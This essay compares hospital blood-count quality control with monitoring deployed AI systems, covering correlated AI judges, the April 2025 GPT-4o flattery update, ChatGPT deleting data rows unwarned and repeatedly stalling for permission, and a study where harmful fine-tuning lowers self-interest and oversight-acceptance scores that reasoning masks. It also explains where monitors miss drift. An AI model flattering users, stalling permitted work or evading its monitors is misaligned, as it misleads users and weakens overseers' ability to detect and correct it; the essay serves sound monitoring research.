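Suppose that 1 in 10,000 conversations contains a fault, and that an AI judge, a model that scores another model's answers, has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In a million conversations, the judge flags 90 of the 100 that contain faults. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, or about 10,000 conversations. Fewer than 1% of its flags are correct, and a reviewer has to read about 112 flagged conversations, on average, to find one fault. If 14% of conversations contained a fault, 94% of the same judge's flags would be correct.

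*Performance analysis of a machine learning flagging system* reports that software looking for signs of bowel cancer in routine blood counts flagged 3,326 people, of whom 3,198 did not have the cancer, so about 4% of its flags were right. Flagging can still be worthwhile, because those flagged had a much higher risk than other people and the follow-up test can find a cancer early. The researchers also checked the records of 97 people with false alarms and found that 69% were taking blood-thinning drugs, compared with 22% of everyone eligible for the study. Age may partly explain this difference, but the drugs can cause bleeding that alters a blood count. Looking for a common cause of false alarms could also improve an AI monitor.

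Rare faults also make it difficult to detect drift by watching the total number of flags instead of reviewing each one. If the fault in the example became twice as common, the judge would raise about 89 more flags per million conversations. Two batches of a million would typically differ by about 140 flags by chance alone, so an operator would probably not notice the increase.

One remedy is a second check. Another is to look where faults are more likely. In Iowa, more than half of the samples from children's intensive care units had at least one flag, compared with about 10% or fewer from most outpatient clinics. An AI operator could concentrate on very long conversations or the days after an update.

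### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

Suppose a second judge of equal quality checks everything the first one flags, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's. It confirms 81 of the 90 real faults and only about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms, so nearly half of the roughly 181 remaining flags are correct. If the fault became twice as common, it would now add about 81 flags to that total, far more than chance would explain.

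The gain depends on the second judge being wrong about different conversations from the first. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, all released in 2024 or 2025. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each pair was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

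If the nine models had made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model scored 71.8%. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, although fewer than one such case would be expected by chance. Kohli converts the average correlation between two models' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

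$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges could not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The task may exaggerate the problem, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the effective number was also about two on a separate task in which the models had to choose the better of two answers. The correlation fits Kim and colleagues' finding that models often choose the same wrong answer.

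The same correlation would ruin most of the benefit of a second judge. If each judge is wrong with probability e, the chance that both are wrong about the same conversation is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \varphi\,e(1-e)$$

For false alarms, e is 0.01. The chance of both errors occurring together is 0.0001 if they are unrelated and about 0.004, or 40 times as high, if φ = 0.391.

| Flags per million conversations | Real faults | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
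|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Two judges with unrelated errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Two judges with correlated errors | 85 | 4,000 | 2% |

Nobody knows whether judges that look for rare faults would be as correlated as Kohli's, but even a much smaller correlation of φ = 0.05 would leave about 600 false alarms instead of 100.

Choosing judges from different companies helps only partly, since Kohli's panel already included judges from different companies. Using a judge from the same model family as the system it checks may be worse. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four families it tested favoured answers from their own family.

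In the laboratory's second check, a technologist looks at a cell's shape and colour, whereas the analyser infers its type from electrical and optical signals, so the technologist will often not repeat the analyser's errors. An AI operator can also base its second check on different evidence, such as by running the code that a model wrote, comparing a claim with a source, or reading the log to see whether the model sent an email it reported sending. *JuryProbe (2026)* takes this approach to factual claims. When a panel of judges accepts a claim but the risk of a shared mistake is high, the system checks the claim against evidence instead of asking more judges.

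### Failures that no rule describes

All these checks look for faults that someone has thought of. In 2022 a hospital laboratory in Valencia made a blood slide for a man in intensive care because his white cell count was high and the analyser had reported immature cells. The slide confirmed the immature cells and also showed blue-green specks inside 1–2% of his neutrophils. *Blue-green neutrophilic inclusion bodies with concurrent liver failure* (Sierra Rivera, García Valdelvira and colleagues, 2022) explains that analysers cannot detect these specks and that most patients who have them are close to death. The laboratory ran more liver tests and told the man's doctor at once, but he died a few hours later.

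None of the 41 rules covers blue-green specks, which were first described in 2009 in patients with liver disease, according to *Neutrophil green inclusions combined with hemophagocytosis in peripheral blood after bee sting*. Someone in Valencia found them because an unrelated flag had prompted a microscope review of the slide, and a person looking at a slide can notice features that no rule covers.

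*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for finding failures in ChatGPT without a list of faults to look for. AI judges search past conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that the user is becoming upset or frustrated. They then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and group similar cases.

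In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT's code deleted whole rows without a warning or a backup. The request was ambiguous, so the mistake became obvious only when the user complained. In another, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking permission to continue instead of doing the task. Each question was harmless, and a judge that scored one reply at a time would probably have passed them all.

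The closest match to the blue-green specks is a conversation in which ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common request in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation because the message mentioned distress, which looked like distress about ChatGPT's answers. Sheahan calls it a "fortunate catch".

Users' reactions are a weak signal. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. If 1 in 100 other conversations contained a violation, only about 2 in 100 of the conversations with worsening moods would. Detecting violations therefore depends mostly on the judges, which have improved. In a test against human experts' labels, GPT-5 found more of the real problems, with fewer false alarms, than two older OpenAI models did.

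The method can also miss faults that users like. A technologist examines the cells themselves, but the search for worsening moods looks for a fault's effect on the user. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer flattering replies, so a model that becomes more flattering may produce fewer unhappy conversations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released such a model by mistake. On 24 April 2025 it began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

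OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the adjustments together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The small group seemed to like the new model. Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for a release measured flattery.

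Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between good measurements and a vague objection from experienced people. It released the model because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

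The A/B test was less independent of training than it looked, because training had rewarded the model for pleasing users and the test checked whether it pleased them. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both. The testers, however, were using different evidence.

OpenAI's staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, which was quick because it needed no new weights. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

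In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first account, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It promised broader changes in its later account. Problems with honesty, reliability or personality can now block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B test looks good. OpenAI also added tests for flattery, planned trials with volunteers before some releases, and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

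A laboratory would treat the testers' unease as a suspect flag and hold the release until someone had looked into it. But OpenAI does not say how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out harmless. Without that number, nobody can calculate the positive predictive value of their unease or judge whether a delay would usually be justified. OpenAI could get that number by recording every objection before a release and checking later which ones were right.

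### What would show that routine screening helps

Even an accurate monitor may not make users better off, as doctors have learned from testing people who feel well. In a survey of 325 US primary care doctors, *Testing Practices, Interpretation, and Diagnostic Evaluation of Iron Deficiency Anemia* found that 77% would order a blood count for at least some new patients without symptoms. Yet routine blood tests have no proven value for finding disease early in young, healthy people, according to *Perspective of healthy asymptomatic patients requesting general blood tests from their physicians* (Shaked, Levkovich and colleagues, 2019).

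The best evidence comes from trials of general health checks, which combine several tests. *General health checks for reducing illness and mortality*, a 2019 Cochrane review, pooled 11 trials with 233,298 participants and 21,535 deaths. People offered health checks were as likely to die as people who were not (risk ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.03). The reviewers suggest that doctors already identify many high-risk people during visits for other reasons, and that those at greatest risk may not attend health checks.

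A newer review, *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of general health checks in adults* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers 56 studies. Health checks led to more diagnoses and more preventive care, but 10 of the 13 randomised trials that measured deaths found no significant reduction. Studies that compared people who had health checks with people who did not, without randomising them, had more favourable results, probably in part because health-conscious people are more likely to attend. These reviews do not isolate the effect of the blood count, so they are only indirect evidence about it.

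Results can also depend on which outcome researchers choose. In the NHS-Galleri trial, half of about 142,000 people in England had a yearly blood test for signs of many cancers. The trial's main goal was to reduce the combined number of stage 3 and 4 cancers, which the test did not do. It did reduce stage 4 diagnoses by at least 20% in the second and third years. The researchers do not yet know whether it prevents deaths.

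According to The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint*, screening found 1,173 cancers in the group that had the test and 290 in the other group, a difference of 883. The total number of cancers, however they were found, was 3,637 in the first group and 3,400 in the second, a difference of only 237. Most of the additional cancers found by screening would apparently have been found during the trial anyway, and some of the rest might never have caused harm.

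The number of faults an AI monitor finds is an equally poor measure of its value, because any new monitor will find some, including faults that users would have reported the next day. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI recognised the problem within about three days of starting the release. A routine panel run only after the release could have shortened the episode by a few days at most, whereas a test for flattery beforehand might have prevented it.

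A better measure is how much harm reaches users. An operator with several hundred separate deployments could randomly assign half of them to routine screening and leave the others with the usual logs and complaints. After six months, reviewers who did not know which deployments had been screened would read a random sample of conversations from both groups and count the serious faults. The operator would also compare how long faults lasted, measured from the change that caused them rather than from the day someone noticed them.

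The trial would have to concentrate on more common faults, because reviewers would have to read about a million conversations to find 100 examples of a fault that occurs in 1 of 10,000. If screening revealed a fault in a model that all the deployments shared, the operator would presumably repair it everywhere, which would also help the unscreened group and hide some of the benefit of screening. Randomising independent operators that use different models would avoid this, but there may be too few of them.

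AI screening might work even though health checks have had disappointing results. A false alarm in a patient can lead to an invasive test, while a false alarm about a chatbot usually takes only a reviewer's time, unless the operator withdraws a good update because of it. One confirmed fault can also lead to a repair that protects every user. Screening would probably help most with faults that users enjoy or cannot see, such as flattery or a subtly wrong medical answer, because users are least likely to complain about them.

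## Telling a change in the system from a change in the instrument

Before doctors look for the cause of an abnormal blood count, the laboratory has to confirm that the patient's blood is really abnormal. The analyser may have drifted, the sample may have spoiled, or the tube may hold someone else's blood. An auditor of an AI system has the same problem, since a score can change because of the judge, the test questions, the servers or the users even when the model has not changed.

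### A blood sample that cooled on the way

In December 2017 a laboratory in Zagreb received blood from an injured 90-year-old woman. The analyser counted only 0.99 trillion red cells per litre, about a quarter of the laboratory's lower limit, and gave a haematocrit of 10.2%, yet her haemoglobin was 100 g/L (Topic, Milevoj Kopcinovic and colleagues, 2018, *Effect of cold agglutinins on red blood cell parameters*). Dividing her haemoglobin by her haematocrit gives 980 g of haemoglobin per litre of red cells, which is nearly three times the normal amount and more than a cell can hold.

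The woman's blood contained cold agglutinins, antibodies that make red cells stick together when the blood cools. The analyser had counted small clumps as single cells and left out the largest ones. The clumps did not affect the haemoglobin reading in the same way, because the analyser bursts the cells before measuring it. The laboratory withheld the results and asked for a new sample, which had the same problem. After half an hour at 37 °C, the new sample's red cell count rose from 1.73 to 2.79 trillion per litre, and the haemoglobin concentration inside the cells fell to a normal 333 g/L. The woman was anaemic, but her red cell count was much higher than the first reading.

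A simple rule can catch this error. Haemoglobin in grams per decilitre, multiplied by three, should roughly equal the haematocrit in percent. The woman's first sample had a haemoglobin of 10.0, which predicts a haematocrit of 30, but the measured value was 10.2. The warmed sample had a haemoglobin of 8.4, which predicts 25.2, exactly the value measured. The rule works because healthy red cells contain about 33 g of haemoglobin per decilitre, and 100 divided by 33 is about three. In iron deficiency the concentration may drop to 28, which raises the multiplier to about 3.6. A result that breaks the rule needs checking, but it can still be correct.

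An auditor can build similar checks into an AI panel. Refusals are usually short, so if a judge's count of refusals doubles while the share of short replies stays the same, the auditor should read some replies before concluding that the model has changed. When GPT-4's score on programming problems fell in 2023, a count of replies that began with formatting marks would have shown why the automatic judge was rejecting them.

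### Control samples and control charts

Laboratories also test the analyser directly, using stabilised blood with known values. Wadsworth Center's *IQCP Requirements CLIA To NYS* (2021) sets out US rules that require at least two of these control materials, at different concentrations, on every day of patient testing. Many blood count laboratories use three. One common product has haemoglobin levels of 60, 128 and 168 g/L, so it can reveal an analyser that is accurate in the middle of the range but wrong at one end.

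*Internal Quality Control (IQC)* (Feehely and Rada, 2025) describes the procedure. The laboratory measures a new batch of control material at least 20 times over several days and calculates the mean and standard deviation. It then plots each later result on a Levey-Jennings chart, which has lines at the mean and at one, two and three standard deviations from it. A sudden jump may follow a repair or a new calibration. Six or more results that drift in one direction can mean that a light source is failing. If every result is slightly low, protein may have built up in the opening the cells pass through.

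Even when nothing is wrong, about one control result in 20 will fall more than two standard deviations from the mean. Many laboratories therefore use the Westgard rules, under which they reject a run if one control is more than three standard deviations out, if two out of three are more than two standard deviations out on the same side, or if 12 in a row lie on the same side of the mean. With a sound analyser, any given 12 consecutive results have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of all falling on the same side. When a control and its repeat both fail, the laboratory holds patients' results until it has found the cause.

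These limits can still be too strict. *Rationale for using insensitive quality control rules for today's hematology analyzers* (Cembrowski, Smith and Tung, 2010) compared the imprecision of more than 100 analysers with the largest error that would leave a result medically usable. For most measures, an error had to exceed four standard deviations before it could mislead a doctor, so the paper recommends alarms at 3.5 to 4.5 standard deviations. It also cites a survey of 505 institutions, mostly in the United States, in which 31% of laboratories had a policy of repeating all rejected patient samples but only 4% followed it. An AI operator can expect staff who receive many trivial alarms to ignore the rules too.

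How much checking is needed also depends on the measurement. *Evaluation of a Six Sigma‐Based Dynamic Quality Control Strategy for Hematology Analysis* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that in six Chinese hospitals the margin for error was more than six times the analyser's imprecision for haemoglobin, but only about three times for platelets. Its scheme checks the most reliable measurements once a day and the least reliable every four hours.

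Control blood also changes. As it ages, its red cells take on fluid, and the mean cell volume can rise by 2 femtolitres. Some cells burst, which lowers the red cell count, and the analyser may count the fragments as platelets. Feehely and Rada advise laboratories to plan for these changes. If the mean cell volume starts at 84 femtolitres and usually rises to 86, the laboratory sets the target at 85.

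For an AI judge, the control sample can be a few hundred saved answers that people have labelled. The auditor has the judge label them again before each round of testing, and if its labels change, the judge has changed. Saved answers do not deteriorate as blood does, but they can become unrepresentative. If the model starts to write in a new style, the judge may mislabel the new answers even if it still labels the old ones correctly.

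The auditor can also check the questions and the testing software by running the whole test on an open model with fixed weights. Kaplan included the unmodified model in every session for this reason.

### Comparing a result with the patient's last one

Control samples cannot reveal that someone put the wrong name on a tube. Laboratories look for this error with the delta check, which compares a patient's result with the previous one. Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed it for this purpose in 1974, according to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*. The check works best for measures that vary little within one person, such as mean cell volume.

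A large difference can also be real, and many laboratories set limits that ordinary changes often cross. *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory* (Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro, 2021) used the 5th and 95th percentiles of the differences between patients' consecutive results, so one pair in ten falls outside the limits. A failed delta check is therefore a reason to examine a sample, but it does not identify what is wrong with it.

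Besides mislabelled tubes, the most common sampling error that delta checks find is dilution with fluid from a drip, according to *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*. Dilution makes haemoglobin, platelets and white cells all appear to drop, and the values recover in the next sample without treatment. AABB's *Machine Learning May Help Spot Contaminated Blood Counts* (2025) reports on a study at two US centres, where experts reviewed 1,000 sets of three consecutive blood counts. They judged that 5.3% of the middle samples at one centre and 3.7% at the other were contaminated. In a separate group of patients who received red cells after the middle sample, the experts thought about 8% of the transfusions might have been unnecessary.

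The AI counterpart of a mislabelled tube is a request that reaches a different model from the one specified. An auditor might notice that reply length, formatting and frequent phrases all changed at once, after each had been steady for months.

Repeating a test makes sense when an AI system seems to change suddenly, but a normal second result is less reassuring than it is for blood. A patient's haemoglobin does not fall by a fifth and recover within an hour, so a quick recovery suggests a bad sample. An AI service can fail on some requests and work on others, as happened when routing errors affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, so the auditor may have encountered a real fault on the first test and missed it on the second.

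### Bull's moving average

Laboratories run control samples only at intervals, so an analyser can drift between checks. In the 1970s Brian Bull developed a way to use patients' ordinary results as a control. Abbott's *CELL-DYN 3200 System Operator's Manual* (2001) explains that red cells work best within a narrow range of size and haemoglobin content, and that the body changes the number of cells before it changes their average size. One patient may have unusual cells, but the average across a laboratory's patients varies by no more than 0.5% from day to day if the mix of patients stays the same. Data from 1,767 hospitals gave an average mean cell volume of 89.9 femtolitres.

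The analyser calculates an average for every 20 patients and warns the operator if it is more than 3%, or about 2.7 femtolitres, from the target. One patient with very large cells could distort an ordinary average. Bull's formula therefore takes the square root of each patient's deviation from the running average, keeping the plus or minus sign, averages the 20 roots and squares the result. If one patient is 25 femtolitres above the running average and the other 19 are on it, an ordinary average rises by 1.25 femtolitres, but Bull's rises by only 0.06. If all 20 patients are 2 femtolitres above, both averages rise by 2. The formula responds mainly to changes that affect every reading, as analyser drift does, rather than to changes that disease causes in some patients' cells.

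The method fails when the patients change. Feehely and Rada warn that a batch of samples from children, cancer patients or people with kidney disease can set off the alarm. Cembrowski and colleagues add that patient averages also shift with room temperature. Under Feehely and Rada's example policy, the lab stops testing only after five or six batches fall outside the limits without an explanation.

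An AI operator can use Bull's reasoning to check a judge that scores many deployments. If scores for flattery jump on the same day in 40 deployments that run unrelated models, the judge is the most likely cause, because they all share it. A slow rise over a year would be harder to interpret, because the models may all have become more flattering. Rescoring the saved answers would show whether the judge had changed.

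Changes in what users ask are a greater difficulty. Students may ask a chatbot different questions in exam season, and a news story can change what people ask about within hours. The average red cell is stable to within 0.5% because the body regulates it, but no known measure of AI conversations is that stable.

### Finding the part that changed

Together, these checks can narrow down why a score changed. The table shows which readings should shift if only one part of the setup has changed.

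| What changed | Live conversations | Fixed questions to the system | Same questions to a fixed reference model | Saved answers, scored again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Changes | Same | Same | Same |
| Model or its servers | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |
| Judge | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Questions or testing software | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |

The table does not separate the model from its servers. The distinction hardly matters to a user, since both are part of the deployment and either can spoil an answer. But for someone who wants to know whether the provider retrained the model, the servers are part of the instrument. An auditor can run an open model's weights on another machine and compare the results, but only the provider can make that comparison for a closed model.

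### A control chart for refusals

Suppose that a chatbot normally refuses 2% of requests and that its operator has a judge score 5,000 randomly chosen conversations a day. If chance is the only source of variation, the upper limit on a chart with limits at three standard deviations is

$$0.02 + 3\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{5000}} \approx 0.026$$

or about 2.6%. If the true rate rises to 2.3%, a day's result has only about an 8% chance of exceeding the limit, so the operator would wait 12 days on average for an alarm. By then, a chatbot with a million conversations a day would have refused about 36,000 more requests than usual.

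An exponentially weighted moving average combines each day's result with the earlier ones. Laboratories use it on patients' results as an alternative to Bull's formula, as *Optimizing moving average control procedures for small-volume laboratories* describes. If x is today's rate, z the weighted average and λ the weight given to the newest day, then

$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda)z_{t-1}, \qquad \text{upper limit} = p + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}}$$

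where p is the usual rate and σ the standard deviation of one day's result, here 0.198 percentage points. With a weight of 0.2, the square root is one third, so the limit is 2.198%. After the true rate rises to 2.3%, the expected average develops as follows.

| Days since the rise | Expected weighted average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000% |
| 1 | 2.060% |
| 2 | 2.108% |
| 3 | 2.146% |
| 4 | 2.177% |
| 5 | 2.202% |

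The expected average crosses the limit on the fifth day, though the actual alarm may come earlier or later by chance. If the system hasn't changed, either chart would raise a false alarm about once a year or less. The daily chart is still useful because it reacts at once to a large change, such as a jump to 4%.

These limits assume the true rate is the same every day. If weekends and news events make it vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the total standard deviation rises to 0.28 points. The limit for the weighted average becomes 2.28%, and the expected average takes 13 days to cross it. An operator should therefore set limits from its own records, as laboratories do. More conversations per day would reduce the sampling error but not the variation between days.

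### How much an unchanged AI system varies

In a null test, an auditor measures an unchanged system twice, so any difference must come from chance or from the instrument. Several studies from 2026 show how large these differences can be.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, had AI agents repair 500 real software faults. They tested three models with two kinds of agent software and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

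Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. At that setting the software should always pick the most probable token, but computers round their calculations, and the rounding can depend on how a server groups requests. This can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. The agents' attempts often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and a small early difference could lead to a different approach to the problem.

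If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the formula for comparing two blood tests implies that two runs have to differ by about 4.2 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Averaging ten runs of each version would lower the required difference to 1.3 points.

Some tasks contribute much more to the variation than others. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that a coding agent had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point index over five runs. The agent passed 15 of the 32 test cases every time and failed one every time, while its results on the other 16 varied. A failure on a case that the agent has passed dozens of times is much better evidence of drift than a failure on a case where its results already vary.

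Score differences that hardly affect a ranking can still look like drift. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, the standard deviation over three rounds ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points. The top agent scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%. It came first each time, but an auditor who saw only the last two scores might have concluded that it had improved by more than 7 points.

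Differences in wording are more common than differences in scores. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated identical prompts at temperature zero. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for a small Llama model, which would be about seven and three distinct answers in 30 runs. Nicholson compared only the words, so many of the answers may have meant the same thing.

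A model's scores can also vary with the time of day and the day of the week. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours, from August to October 2025. They found no trend over the three months, but about 20% of the variation in the average score followed daily and weekly cycles. The highest and lowest points of these cycles differed by 14% of the full scale.

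Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may answer with methods that use less computation when their servers are busy, but they could not observe the servers. The study covers only one problem and one model, so other tasks may not show this pattern. Still, an auditor who tested one version on Monday morning and the next on Saturday night could mistake a weekly cycle for drift. Borai and colleagues avoided a similar error by taking blood only in the morning. For AI, alternating between the versions throughout the week is better, because a test that always runs at a quiet hour would miss a fault that appears only under heavy load.

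### Kaplan's calibrated test

Kaplan's October 2026 study applied the laboratory's methods most fully. He trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on sets of 6,000 medical questions with answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. He then compared each version with one trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of the training itself. These versions resemble control samples, except that they have no correct reading, because nobody knew in advance how far 50% harmful data should move a score.

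The self-interest test had 30 questions in six wordings each. Kaplan counted these as 30 independent questions rather than 180, because a model that fails one wording is likely to fail the others. In the null tests, every model version answered every question twice. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two sets of answers excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

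Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as the change the test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, so halving it takes four times as many questions. On self-interest, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. The test is most precise for a model that nearly always gives the same kind of answer. On harmful requests, where Kaplan used 35 questions, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points.

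The judge caused 2–16% of the random variation in self-interest scores, and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' replies. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision far more than using a better judge. But Kaplan measured the judge's share by having it score the same replies twice, which can show that its scoring is inconsistent but can't detect mistakes it makes both times.

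He argues that consistent mistakes cancel, because the same judge scores the model before and after the change. This is only partly true. If a judge's error rates stay the same, then

$$\text{measured change} = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times \text{true change}$$

False alarms add the same kind of error to both scores, but any inaccuracy in the judge shrinks the difference between them. The judge for harmful medical advice caught 77% of known harmful answers and flagged none of the correct ones, so when it flagged 54% of a model's answers, the true figure was probably about 70%.

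A model's new habits can also change how often the judge is wrong. With reasoning off, training on correct advice seemed to improve Qwen's self-interest score by 5 points. But some replies were based on a misreading of the question. When Kaplan left them out, the gain fell to 2.5 points and could have been due to chance. A null test cannot detect this problem, because both of its samples come from a model with the same habits.

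A calibrated test also needs a separate score for each dimension. In Kaplan's first trial, harmful training lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while self-interest fell by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16. When he repeated the test with new questions, self-interest fell by 12 points. A smaller drop was likely because he had chosen that dimension for its large effect.

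### Drift that reasoning hides

Kaplan's main finding is that reasoning can mask a change in the weights, and his results across a range of doses show by how much. The table gives the percentage-point change in acceptable self-interest answers compared with the version trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama (has no reasoning phase) |
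|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

If an operator tested the 75% version of Qwen only with reasoning on and later switched reasoning off to save money, the model would behave much worse even though its weights hadn't changed. In the Zagreb case, the same blood also gave different readings under different conditions, but only the warm reading was right. Each of Qwen's readings is right for the setting in which Kaplan took it, so an auditor needs to test every setting that people use.

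A little reasoning hid most of the change. In another experiment with 75% harmful data, the share of acceptable answers fell 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of it. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also appeared to hide some of the drop, but the effect was smaller and the result is uncertain. The judge found the model's reasoning acceptable about as often as its answers, which suggests the model was not planning bad behaviour and concealing it.

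Kaplan offers several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the original safety training take effect again. Part of the effect comes from the scale, since reasoning pushes every version towards 100% and leaves less room for differences, but this could not hide a gap of 30 points.

When 75% of the training data was harmful, Qwen's internal reading for power-seeking shifted 71% as far as it did at 100%. But training on correct medical advice had already shifted this reading about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the model's answers more self-interested. The reading was therefore sensitive to change but not specific to harm. Repeating the training with a different random starting point also changed some readings by about 20% of the full shift, while changing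 the test prompts changed them by only 1–3%. Error bars based on the prompts alone would therefore make the readings look far more precise than they are.

The servers also introduced error. The unmodified Qwen's scores differed by up to 3 points between server instances, about as much as the smallest drift Kaplan could detect with reasoning on. He measured most of the reasoning-on doses on different instances from the version he compared them with, so small differences in that column of the table mean little. Differences between servers are too small to explain the drops of 9 to 12 points at the highest doses, and they don't affect the reasoning-off comparisons, which he ran on the same server.

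Both models are small, and Kaplan did only one training run for most doses. He has not shown that reasoning hides drift as completely in larger models, and he tested only changes he made himself by fine-tuning, not a provider's updates. He could also retest any version of his models, whereas an auditor of a commercial model can retest an old version only while the provider still offers it.

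## Setting a new baseline when the system is updated

When a provider replaces a model, an auditor has to decide which old readings still apply. Doctors make a similar decision when a patient becomes pregnant, as do laboratories when they buy a new analyser.

### Separate ranges for pregnancy

A pregnant woman's blood volume rises by 40–50%. Most of the increase is plasma, the liquid part of blood, so her red cells become more dilute and her haemoglobin falls. The intervals below come from *Physiological Changes and Trimester-Specific Reference Intervals for Complete Blood Count Parameters* (So, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which used blood counts from 1,039 pregnant women in South Korea.

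| Stage of pregnancy | Haemoglobin (g/L) | White cells (billion/L) | Platelets (billion/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trimester | 113–143 | 5.1–12.1 | 184–374 |
| Second trimester | 101–133 | 6.1–13.5 | 164–356 |
| Third trimester | 101–141 | 5.6–12.4 | 145–349 |

A haemoglobin of 107 g/L is normal in the second trimester. A doctor who compared it with the reference interval for non-pregnant women might diagnose anaemia and prescribe unnecessary iron.

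Some measures can keep their old reference range. *Hematological parameters of the blood count in a healthy population* compares 3,908 pregnant women in north-west Morocco with 7,035 who were not pregnant. The haemoglobin range was 94–137 g/L in the pregnant women and 110–148 g/L in the others, but the ranges for mean cell volume were almost the same (74–96 and 75–95 femtolitres). Unusually small red cells therefore still suggest iron deficiency or thalassaemia in a pregnant woman.

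A new range can also hide illness. The fetus needs iron, so part of the fall in haemoglobin may come from a real deficiency. The World Health Organization defines anaemia as a haemoglobin below 105 g/L in the second trimester and below 110 g/L in the third, but the Korean intervals for both start at 101 g/L. In an earlier Korean study, 22.5% of women were anaemic by the official limits in the second trimester and 27.1% in the third. So and colleagues argue that limits based on other populations may not suit Korean women. But their study included no iron tests, so their intervals may hide the same kind of anaemia that Borai and colleagues found in Saudi Arabia.

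### Checking an old range on a new analyser

When a laboratory gets a new analyser, it measures the same samples on the old and new machines and fits a straight line to the pairs of results. If the machines agree, the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, describe a device that photographs blood and uses machine learning to estimate the blood count. Its maker, Sight Diagnostics, used the slope and intercept to judge it against a standard method.

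A laboratory can also use the line to transfer an interval from one machine to another. If the new machine's haemoglobin reading is 1.02 times the old one plus 1 g/L, the Saudi men's interval of 136–180 g/L becomes 140–185 g/L.

The laboratory then tests the interval on 20 healthy local people and accepts it if no more than two of them fall outside, as *Verification of quantitative analytical methods in medical laboratories* explains. If p is the true share of healthy people who fall outside, the chance of acceptance is

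$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{20}{k}p^k(1-p)^{20-k}$$

A sound interval has a p of 5%, and the test wrongly rejects it about 8% of the time. If p is 15%, the test still accepts the interval about 40% of the time.

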